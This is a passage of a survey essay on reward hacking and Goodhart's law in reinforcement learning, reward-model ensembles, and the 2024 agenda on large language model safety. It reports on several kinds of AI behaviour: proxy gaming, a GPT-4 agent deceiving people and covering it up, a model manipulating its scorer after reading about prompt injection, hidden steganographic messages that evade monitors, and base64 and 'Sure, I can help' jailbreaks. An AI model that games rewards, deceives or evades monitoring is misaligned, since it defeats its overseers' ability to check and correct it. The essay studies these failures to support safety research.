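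Requiring the proxy return to increase doesn't remove the symmetry. If the two returns rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, moving from the policy with the lower proxy return to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. This matters only if training would reach the starting policy, which it might if that policy is simple. An agent could learn simple, useful behavior early on, leading its designers to trust the proxy, and then lose that behavior as training continued. Skalse and colleagues therefore propose weighting disagreements by how likely training is to encounter them, though they don't say how to estimate that likelihood.

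The experiments they cite fit this more cautious reading. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxies for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had earlier proved more about the size of the damage, showing that a proxy that leaves out some of what people value can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. But their result needs economic assumptions, such as each additional unit of a good being worth less than the last, whereas the 2022 theorem applies to any finite environment.

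### Narrow tasks and broad values

Designers usually want a reward function to cover one task, such as washing dishes, rather than everything people care about. Skalse and colleagues argue that this isn't safe. If the true reward expresses broad human values, the reward for a narrow task is a proxy for it, and the theorem implies that the pair is hackable. They conclude that reward functions must encode broad values or risk being hacked. Since encoding broad values may be too hard, they suggest considering alternatives to maximizing a reward, such as imitating human demonstrations or using quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few percent of policies.

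The argument against narrow rewards is sound, but it doesn't favour broad ones. A reward function that captured human values almost perfectly would also be hackable, because the theorem exempts only one that is equivalent to those values. The case for including more of what people value has to be that it makes the possible losses smaller or less likely, which the theorem doesn't address.

The same gap affects their claims about reward models. They call learned rewards "almost certainly hackable", which follows from the theorem because a network trained on a limited number of human judgements won't match the true reward exactly. They then conclude that one can't optimize such rewards safely, but that requires further evidence about what training does. They also write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and noted in 2022 that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking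 in practice, with some care.

Skalse and colleagues advise developers to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the paper, which covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and only rewards that depend on the current step, not on the agent's earlier history.

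## Weaker definitions and experiments with learned reward models

The 2022 theorem does not show how far developers can optimize a particular imperfect proxy before the true return starts to fall. Work from 2023 and 2024 partly answered this under weaker conditions than unhackability, and Krueger's group tested whether several learned reward models together are harder to hack than one. Studies from 2025 and 2026 revised some of these results.

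### Why the true return rises and then falls

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on a proxy will first raise the true return and later lower it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explained geometrically when this happens. Joar Skalse, the first author of the 2022 paper, was a co-author.

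As in that paper, each policy's visit counts define a point in space, and each reward function is an arrow. The points for all possible policies fill a flat-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Training moves the policy through this solid, roughly in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

Suppose a cleaning robot only chooses how often to clean an attic and a bedroom, so that the solid is a square. The proxy gives 2 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom. But someone is asleep in the bedroom, so the true reward is 2 for the attic and −1 for the bedroom. If the robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, training goes like this:

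| Stage | Attic | Bedroom | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Edge of the square | 100% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 3 | 1 |

At first the robot moves in exactly the proxy's direction. This raises the true return because the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart (here about 53). At the edge, the robot already cleans the attic every time, so it can raise the proxy return only by cleaning the bedroom more, which wakes the sleeper.

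A real task has many such boundaries, and each time training hits one, it changes direction and may start to lower the true return. The proxy return also rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn, which makes a fall in the true return more likely. If the angle between the two rewards is small enough, no turn lowers the true return. In the example, the true return would have kept rising to the end for any true reward within about 27 degrees of the proxy.

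Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards, using small gridworlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the combinations. Because they made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second random reward, the figure shows that the pattern is common among such mixtures, not how often designers' own proxies fail.

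### When to stop

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping in time. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward. Training should stop at policy $\pi_i$ as soon as the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance between visit counts. On the right is the length of the proxy's arrow, counting only directions in which visit counts can vary, multiplied by the sine of the angle. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem and corollary have it right.)

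In the example, the arrow's length is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and with $\theta = 53°$ the threshold is about 1.79. The gain per unit is 2.24 before the edge but only 1 along it, which is below the threshold, so the robot stops at the edge, where its true return is highest.

The rule works because a step that gains less than the threshold would lower the return under at least one reward function within the angle $\theta$. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, the rule also picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true return. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment.

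The drawback is that training often stops too soon. If nobody is asleep and the proxy is exactly right, a designer who knows only that the angle is at most 53 degrees still stops the robot at 2.75 instead of 3. In the experiments, the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in random environments to 44% in gridworlds with a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average loss there.

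The designer also has to know the angle. If the true reward lies outside it, the guarantee fails, and training can do as much damage as it would without the rule. For a large network, even the visit counts are hard to estimate. The rule therefore suits cases where avoiding a fall in true reward matters more than performance, and where an expensive but reliable check, such as expert judgement, can limit how large the angle could be.

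Outside this setting, factors other than the angle also matter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies Goodhart's law without assuming any particular kind of learning. Earlier work of this kind found that the outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the proxy's error. If the highest proxy scores come mostly from huge errors, selecting for high scores mostly selects for error. The 2025 paper adds that the outcome also depends on the relationship between the goal and the error.

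### Hacking relative to a reference policy

A designer who rewards self-driving cars for average speed probably has ordinary traffic in mind, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan started from this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. They define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A reward function is an *r-correlated* proxy if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with a policy that is optimal for it.

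In a traffic simulator, training on average speed taught the cars to block the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The following version, with invented numbers, shows how this definition differs from the 2022 one:

| Policy | Average speed (proxy) | Average commute in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human driving | 50 | 30 |
| Merge smoothly | 55 | 26 |
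| Slightly favour the highway | 57 | 27 |
| Block the on-ramps | 70 | 200 |

Under the 2022 definition, speed is hackable whether or not the cars can block the ramps, because merging smoothly gives shorter commutes but a lower speed than favouring the highway. Under the 2024 definition, speed is hackable only if the cars can block the ramps, because the fastest policy is then far worse than human driving. If they can't, the fastest policy gives a 27-minute commute, which is better than human driving, so speed is not hackable even though it is an imperfect proxy.

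The newer definition is closer to what people usually mean by the term. It also avoids the awkward case of the dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change, because a robot that washes dishes is no worse than a reference policy that washes them badly. But the threshold depends on how good the reference policy is. If traffic were so bad that the usual commute took four hours, blocking the ramps would no longer count as hacking.

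A weaker definition also makes positive results possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it and proves that, under its assumptions, optimizing a repaired proxy never produces a policy worse than the reference policy. Under the 2022 definition, a repair would have to make the proxy equivalent to the true reward.

Some harmful errors fall outside the definition. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad answer that scores above the policy's current average but below the best answer. When this happens, the policy may never become worse than the reference.

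### Penalizing unusual behaviour

Blocking on-ramps is something human drivers hardly ever do, so the correlation between speed and commute time says little about it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize a policy for visit counts that differ from the reference policy's. They measure the difference by the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$. To compute it, one takes how many times more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does, averages this over the new policy's own visits, and subtracts 1. If $\Delta$ is a policy's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the reward, then

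$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and a $\chi^2$ of 0.36, the true gain is at least $(0.5 - 0.36)/0.8 = 0.175$. With a $\chi^2$ of 4, the lower bound is −0.875, so the true return could have fallen. The bound doesn't apply to policies that do things the reference policy never does. A policy with a positive bound may not exist, but a developer who finds one knows that the true return has improved.

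Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's action probabilities and the original model's. It differs in two ways:

- KL divergence punishes rare behaviour much less. If the reference policy does something once in 1,000 visits and the new policy does it half the time, the KL divergence is about 2.8. The $\chi^2$ divergence is about 249, and even its square root, which the penalty uses, is about 16.
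- Small changes in action probabilities can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy ended up with blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulators where the proxy was known to cause trouble. These are the median true returns, with the best penalty weight for each method (higher is better):

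| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The visit-count penalty did best in each column. In the glucose simulator it got most of the way to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it barely helped compared with training on the true reward, which gave −2.65. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalizing actions and penalizing visit counts are equivalent, and $\chi^2$ did only slightly better than KL. The results also slightly overstate how well all the penalties work, because choosing the best weight required the true reward, which a designer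 wouldn't have.

Two 2026 papers found further limits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, noticed that the trained policies still visited states that the reference policy never did. The penalty relies on a second network to estimate how unusual each state and action is, and this network had received too little training. Training it longer made the policies more robust. They also derived a tighter bound by working out the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy:

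$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

In the example above, this guarantees a gain of 0.20 instead of 0.175. Policies trained on this bound had similar true returns to the earlier ones and better worst-case returns, which is unsurprising because they were optimized for the worst case.

The other limit is harder to fix, because a good policy may be just as unusual as a bad one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe one, one that hacks the proxy, and the intended one, which is trained on the true reward. It tests whether any penalty weight would rank the intended policy above both others. For one type of policy, a suitable weight existed in all ten runs of one gridworld and in none of the runs of the other three.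 For another type, a suitable weight existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the four gridworlds. Where no weight works, the penalty can't make the intended policy the best choice, though it might still lead to a fourth policy that improves on the safe one.

### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, the proxy is usually a reward model. Training against it tends to improve the answers at first and then make them worse, which researchers call overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) asked whether an ensemble, or group, of reward models would prevent this. Three of the four authors, including Krueger, were at Cambridge.

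Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a method introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and picked the better answer from pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers then trained much smaller reward models, most often with 44 million parameters, on its choices. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran a version in which they flipped 25% of the labels at random.

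Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers combined their scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give a competing answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean (2 versus 1.5) because of one model's high score, which may be wrong. Its lowest score is 1, and its mean minus half the variance is 0. The second answer scores 1.5 on both measures, so both of these more cautious methods rank it higher.

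They tested two ways of optimizing a language model with 1.4 billion parameters:

- In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the reward models pick one. With $n$ up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The cautious methods showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.
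- In policy training with Proximal Policy Optimization, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it at no noticeable cost. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

The benefit remained when the researchers used larger reward models or more data, and adding a fifth reward model to an ensemble of four helped little. This is useful because training a few extra reward models from the same pretrained network takes little compute. But the gold model is also a neural network, so an answer that both it and the ensemble wrongly score highly would look like a success in these experiments.

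*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the expected true reward in best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. Under these conditions, if the expected true reward rises and then falls, sampling more answers won't raise it again. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models only once, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of retraining. Overoptimization became less severe from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the problem never disappeared.

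### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google soon reached a less optimistic conclusion about ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used real human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They could then build ensembles from models with different pretraining or from models that shared it, as those of Coste and colleagues did.

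All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed on the answers that optimization produced, especially if their pretraining differed. In one summarization test, a larger reward model scored the optimized summaries higher than the original model's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used for optimization, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained differently.

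But Eisenstein and colleagues also found hacks that even the more diverse ensembles failed to prevent:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful came to write about half its answers as lists. In the human preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, whether or not people had preferred them.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it easier to avoid mistakes.

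All the reward models gave these changes higher scores, so neither averaging the scores nor penalizing differences between them could help. Differences between an ensemble's scores are a good indicator of uncertainty in borderline cases like those in its training data, but far from that data, all the members can extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and the reward models extended this pattern by giving higher scores to very long ones.

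This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Randomly flipped labels make individual reward models less reliable, but they don't bias all of them in the same direction. Human judgements can contain consistent biases, which the whole ensemble learns. Liu and colleagues also found that an ensemble alone brought only a limited improvement in true return.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared errors matter. If $J$ models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

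$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the error variance $\sigma^2$ to a fifth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance only falls to $0.6\sigma^2$, and adding more models can't bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$. In one test, four real models reduced the variance only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

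Searching through more answers makes the error left after averaging worse. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chosen answer's expected overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the mean error across models and $K$ is the number of answers. For 32 answers and models whose errors each have standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, this bound is 2.63 for one model, 1.18 for five independent models and 2.04 for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

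Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all the models can't be detected from their scores. If every model gives an answer a 9, the scores are the same whether the answer deserves a 9 or a 4. Disagreement can be low when the ensemble is badly wrong, and high when the models' errors mostly cancel out.

In a test on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers, averaging the scores of five reward models raised the rate of picking a correct answer from 32 candidates by about 3 percentage points over a single model. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly did better than the mean, and Eisenstein and colleagues had also found the mean to be at or near the top. The five models still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, though more than a third had at least one correct candidate. The language model that wrote the answers was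 very weak, so these figures may not carry over to stronger ones.

Detecting shared errors therefore requires an outside measure of quality, such as a person or a program that checks answers. If this measure is noisy, the noise looks exactly like an error that all the reward models share. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve this in principle. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the overstatement this way, but their 80 pairs of answers were far too few to give a useful bound. They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

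## The 2024 agenda on the safety of large language models

Krueger's group came to language models through its studies of reward models, but most of its theory concerned agents with a known reward function. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the open problems for large language models, which have no such function. These models are neural networks that have learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Assuring their safety means having good grounds for confidence that they are safe, which takes more than making them safer.

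The survey appeared in April 2024. Krueger and Anwar (2024) announced it on the AI Alignment Forum on June 6, and the peer-reviewed version followed in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Usman Anwar, then a second-year doctoral student of Krueger's, conceived and led the project. The project's website lists 38 authors from AI safety, machine learning, language processing and other fields, including Lauro Langosco and Yoshua Bengio.

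Anwar and colleagues wrote the agenda partly to rebut a growing view that important machine learning research now needs more resources than universities have. They also thought that AI companies' published agendas mostly promoted the approaches each company already favoured. They pictured their typical reader as a first-year doctoral student new to the subject.

They describe 18 challenges in three groups:

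| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Learning from examples in a prompt; measuring capabilities; effects of scale; reasoning; agents built on language models; groups of such agents; trade-offs between safety and performance |
| Development and deployment | Misaligned pretraining; weak finetuning methods; confounded evaluations; unreliable interpretability tools; jailbreaks and prompt injections; poisoned training data and backdoors |
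| Sociotechnical problems | Which values to encode; malicious use; untrustworthy behaviour toward users; economic and social disruption; governance |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, a prompt injection inserts unwanted instructions into the text a model reads, and a backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants through the training data. The agenda lists research questions for each challenge, 214 in all.

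### Goals without a single reward function

Anwar and colleagues do not include goal misgeneralization or reward hacking among the 18 challenges. They mention both briefly in the part on agents, warning that either could lead an agent built on a language model to develop or pursue the wrong goals. The distinctions from the earlier work matter more to the agenda than these mentions suggest, but they become harder to apply.

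Anwar and colleagues contrast the explicit objectives of ordinary reinforcement learning agents with the implicit ones of language models. In CoinRun, a few lines of code define the reward. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting text that people wrote, and finetuning, the shorter training that follows, often rewards it for answers that a reward model scores highly. A user then states a goal in the prompt. Anwar and colleagues add that agents built on language models show many of the cognitive biases of the people who wrote the training text, so it is inaccurate to treat them as simple maximizers.

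Suppose a user asks an LLM agent to free up disk space, and it deletes the only copy of the user's thesis. The instruction was incomplete because it did not mention the thesis. Anwar and colleagues expect such omissions to be common, since people rarely list everything that should stay as it is. But the fault could also lie in finetuning that rewarded finishing quickly, or in a model that learned to be careful in conversation but not with files. The incomplete instruction and the finetuning reward resemble reward misspecification, while the failure to extend caution to files resembles goal misgeneralization. Telling these apart requires deciding which signal counts as the correct reward.

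Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable rewards still applies to any one proxy, such as a reward model, if one treats the text so far as the state. The theorem doesn't help predict which of the signals will shape what the language model does in a new situation.

A language model can also change its behaviour after training, by picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The CoinRun agent's weights were also fixed during its test, but its tendency to run right did not change. One theory of in-context learning is that the model matches the prompt to patterns it already learned. Another is that the model has become a mesa-optimizer and runs its own learning algorithm inside the network.

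The second theory has some support. Mathematicians have proved that a transformer (the usual design for language models) with $2L$ layers can simulate $L$ steps of a standard training algorithm on a small network. In experiments, transformers also seem to learn this way on simple tasks such as fitting a line to data, though researchers disagree about which algorithm they run. In 2024 it was unclear whether training on ordinary text prediction produces the same kind of learning. If an agent can also write to a memory, it may keep learning for as long as people use it, in which case a test before deployment would cover only its starting behaviour.

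### Why training does not assure alignment

A model that imitates internet text also picks up its stereotypes, private information and instructions for crimes. Developers filter the text, but their rules and narrow classifiers miss much of this material because harm often depends on context. Filters have also removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about marginalized groups, which made models worse at the language those groups use. Developers also have to keep some ugly text, because a model trained without any text about slavery or genocide would lack knowledge of that history.

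Korbak and colleagues kept the bad text in the training data and labelled it. During pretraining, they put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence according to estimated human preferences. They then had the model generate text following the "good" marker. This let it learn from harmful text while producing little of it. They found that labelling throughout pretraining was important, whereas a later experiment on PaLM 2, a larger Google model with much more training data, sharply reduced toxic output by labelling only a fraction of the documents. Both experiments labelled text for qualities that a program can score. Extending the method to broader human preferences would probably require a reward model, whose errors would carry over into the labels.

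Finetuning is the main safety measure, and Anwar and colleagues review evidence that its effects are often shallow. One comparison of models before and after finetuning found that finetuning changed the probabilities of only a small fraction of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly those related to disclaimers and style. The difference also shrank as the text got longer. This could explain why many jailbreaks work by getting the model to begin with something like "Sure, I can help". After that, the finetuned model continues much as the original would have. A small amount of further training on harmful examples can also undo the safety training. However, finetuning has sometimes added abilities that the original model lacked, which suggests that its effects are not always shallow.

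How finetuning generalizes is also hard to predict. Safety training done mostly in English carries over to many other languages, but less well to rare ones. It failed to carry over to base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read base64, so attackers used it to encode requests that the model would have refused in plain English. As in the CoinRun failure, the ability carried over to the new situation but the intended behaviour did not.

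In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Results for language models are less encouraging. Clymer and colleagues tested reward models built from language models on many kinds of unfamiliar data. Neither high accuracy on familiar data nor a few training examples of the new kind predicted how well a reward model would do on it.

Developers usually patch flaws by red-teaming, or searching for prompts that produce bad answers, and then training the model on those prompts. Human searchers find only a few. The model can then learn either the general lesson or a superficial feature that the prompts share, which is often simpler. Anwar and colleagues suggest two alternatives. Developers could reward each step of the model's reasoning instead of only its answer. They could also disturb the model's internal activity during training, which might expose failures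 that nobody has found a prompt for.

None of this helps with abilities that developers don't know about. Developers didn't know that GPT-4 could read ciphers until people exploited the ability. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, a smaller and cheaper version, was considerably worse at reading them, so compressing a model might remove obscure abilities. It might also remove useful ones, and Anwar and colleagues leave open which kinds disappear.

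### Telling a wrong goal from a missing ability

Langosco and colleagues knew that their agent was competent because they could watch it jump over obstacles and run past the coin. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, gives only a score. A wrong answer can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it has misunderstood or failed to adopt what the user wants, or that safety training suppresses an ability it still has. Anwar and colleagues consider the second failure the most serious, but benchmark scores can't distinguish it from the other two.

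Part of the trouble is that researchers have no agreed definition of a capability. One proposal in the agenda is to state the inputs for which one claims it. If $f$ is the model, $g$ is the ability (addition, say) and $A$ is a set of inputs, the claim is

$$f|_A \approx g$$

The CoinRun agent collects the coin in this sense if $A$ contains only levels with the coin at the right end. This is more precise than saying that the agent can collect coins, but it does not explain why the agent fails on other levels. A second proposal defines a capability as a computation that some part of the network can perform, whether or not it normally does. This definition would distinguish an unused ability from a missing one if researchers could reliably find such parts.

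Shah and colleagues measure capability by what a model can do after a little tuning. Anwar and colleagues accept that prompting and tuning often reveal abilities, but point out that neither can prove that a model lacks an ability. For example, special prompting and a tool for running code raised GPT-4's score on a set of mathematics problems from 53.9% to 84.3%.

Scores can be too high as well. GPT-4 solved popular programming problems more often than obscure ones, but only if the problems had been online before its training data ended, which suggests it had seen many of the answers. Training can also target the tests themselves, which is another instance of Goodhart's law, with the evaluation as the proxy. ChatGPT showed little stereotyping in simple tests but a lot when users asked it to adopt a persona.

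### Agents and the systems that watch them

When Anwar and colleagues wrote their 2024 agenda, people used language models mainly for search and chat. The researchers expected agents to need automated monitoring, since no person could check everything an agent does, and they expected some agents to evade it. They cite an experiment in which an agent based on GPT-4 deceived people when this made its task easier, even after learning that doing so was illegal, and then tried to cover it up.

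A monitor is a proxy for good behaviour, so an agent that learns from the monitor's feedback may learn to satisfy it without behaving well. The agent may do this even without feedback, because language models can sometimes use facts from their training text that are not in the prompt. In one experiment, Meinke first trained a model on texts that explained prompt injection. When the model was then given a task and told that another language model would score it, it tried to manipulate the scorer instead of doing the task. This is preliminary evidence that writing about a monitoring system can make the system easier to attack if the text ends up in the training data.

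Groups of agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography. Motwani and colleagues found that agents can do this even when instructed not to. They need not intend to deceive anyone. If training rewards agents for joint results and hidden messages improve those results, optimizing the reward can lead them to hide messages, much as it led the traffic simulator's cars to block the on-ramps. In principle, agents could hide messages so well that even a more capable monitor could not find them without their secret key.

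Several of the suggested remedies come from the earlier research. Anwar and colleagues propose the kind of cautious optimization that Coste and colleagues tested with ensembles of reward models, to keep uncertain agents from taking drastic actions. They also suggest that Orseau and colleagues' method for deciding whether something behaves like an agent could help detect when a group of language models acts as a single agent. For monitoring, they recommend combining several systems with different weaknesses. Anwar later focused on whether people can monitor models by reading their written reasoning, and co-wrote a paper on steganography and how it affects monitoring.

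### What interpretability tools can show

Reading a model's internal activity might show whether it has the wrong goal, but the agenda gives reasons to doubt the tools available in 2024. Researchers had explained nearly all of a network's behaviour only for toy problems, such as a type of modular arithmetic. For larger models, many methods rely on probes, the simple classifiers that Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent. A probe is trained on its own data, so it can learn a spurious correlation and seem to find a concept that the model doesn't use.

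Anwar and colleagues want stricter tests of whether an explanation is faithful. A good explanation should let someone predict how the model will behave after a specific change to its input or its internal activity. The edits to the mouse network's cheese channels were tests of this kind. Explanations of a language model are much harder to test, partly because the range of possible inputs is so large.

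Models can also explain themselves by writing out their reasoning before they answer. In experiments by Turpin and colleagues, models often chose a wrong answer when a user hinted that it was correct, and gave plausible reasons for it without mentioning the hint. Human feedback could make this worse if it teaches a model to omit reasoning that people would disapprove of.

The work on proxies raises another worry. A developer might find a signal inside a model that indicates deception and train the model until the signal disappears. The model may then have stopped deceiving, or it may now deceive in a way that the signal no longer picks up.

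Krueger and Anwar argue the sceptical case more strongly in their forum post. They consider forum readers' optimism about interpretability unwarranted, and think that AI systems may not use human concepts, in which case even ideal interpretability tools might fail. Evidence from the chess program AlphaZero only partly supports this. Researchers extracted concepts from it that don't appear in human games. Expert players could understand these concepts, but struggled to learn the ones that conflicted with their own training.

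### Three questions after two years

Research from 2025 and 2026 bears on several of the agenda's questions, though much of it used systems far simpler than a language model.

Question 81 is how to make sure that training on a few red-teamed examples generalizes correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret-based training (2025) is a good answer for gridworlds, where repeating the few informative cases usually corrected the wrong goal. It doesn't transfer directly to language models, because their reward in unusual cases usually comes from a reward model, and the same procedure would amplify the reward model's mistakes. Corrective training could also make the problem worse, since it sometimes strengthened an old preference in Brown and Young's maze agents (2026).

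Question 91 concerns the biases of language models that judge other models' answers, such as preferring long answers or their own. Judges tend to share the preference for length. Afrin and Shihab's 2026 proof about shared errors therefore gives a fairly clear negative answer to whether the natural remedy, using several judges, can replace an outside check. How to get enough outside checks at a reasonable cost is still unsolved.

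Question 98 is "How can we discover (computational) abstractions already present within a neural network?" Among studies of game-playing agents, the best example of progress is the 2025 work by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues on plans in Sokoban networks. But both groups looked for plans because earlier results had suggested that they existed. Anwar and colleagues warn that this kind of search misses any concept the researchers haven't thought of. The network was also tiny compared with a language model, and a Sokoban plan is easy to recognize because one can draw it on the board.

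### Does so broad a list set priorities?

An obvious objection is that a list of 214 questions doesn't show where to start. The questions come with no estimates of importance or difficulty, and they vary widely in scope. Question 72, on adapting a particular technique for auditing training data, could be a student's first project. Question 183 is whether governments should try to slow AI progress. The number of questions per challenge doesn't indicate importance either, since governance has 34 and agents built on language models have 6.

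Krueger and Anwar's stated purpose partly answers the objection that the agenda does not rank its problems. They thought that AI safety researchers, especially junior ones, were crowding into a few topics such as interpretability, jailbreaks and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Because nobody knows which research will prove useful, they wanted to spread people out. A ranking would have worked against that, since many readers would have chosen the problems at the top. The lack of a ranking is more of a problem for funders with fixed budgets than for doctoral students, who can ask their supervisors for advice on priorities.

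The authors prioritized problems that were imminent and relatively undisputed, and sent readers elsewhere for more speculative ones. That probably helped 38 people agree on a text, and it makes the agenda more useful to researchers who doubt the larger risks. The drawback is that a model that hides a wrong goal until after deployment, the case that most worried Shah and colleagues, gets less attention than its possible consequences might justify. Krueger and Anwar acknowledge that the agenda doesn't focus on threats to human existence.

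Their forum post, which they wrote without the other authors, is more opinionated than the agenda and goes further in ranking the problems. It describes removing unknown harmful abilities as highly neglected, and data poisoning as neglected and as alarming as jailbreaks. It also calls the trade-off between safety and performance central to the risk of human extinction, because developers who accept lower performance may lose out to those who don't.

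Anwar and colleagues chose the term "safety-performance trade-offs" over the more common "alignment tax", partly because a tax suggests that anyone who pays it gets an aligned system. One forum reader objected that the new term had much the same flaw, since people would conclude that developers know how to build a safe system and need only give up some performance. The reader was less concerned about current language models than about people in AI governance, most of whom would learn the phrase without reading the caveats.

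Anwar also presented the agenda's 18 challenges outside the forum, in an online BuzzRobot talk called *What makes LLM alignment and safety challenging?*, which 38 people attended. Krueger and Anwar wanted the agenda to draw researchers away from the crowded topics. The talk and the journal publication show that it circulated, but they are weak evidence that it had this effect.

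## How the ideas reached AI laboratories

AI companies now write about both goal misgeneralization and reward hacking, but they may not have learned of either from the Cambridge group. A laboratory might pick up the terms without knowing where they came from. Citing or repeating the group's experiments is much better evidence of influence than using the same terms. If a laboratory runs into the same failure in its own models, the resemblance to the earlier work is not evidence of influence.

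The term "goal misgeneralization" is easier to trace to its source than "reward hacking". It first appeared in the literature in 2022, so anyone who uses it probably got it, directly or indirectly, from the two papers of that year. "Reward hacking" is older than Skalse and colleagues' definition, and many people still use it more loosely. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as pursuing an "unexpected and undesirable strategy" that scores highly but isn't the intended behaviour. This definition doesn't compare the returns of two policies, so Rogero could have written it without the 2022 theory.

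DeepMind took up goal misgeneralization early, when Shah and colleagues demonstrated it in several deep learning systems in 2022.

### Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan

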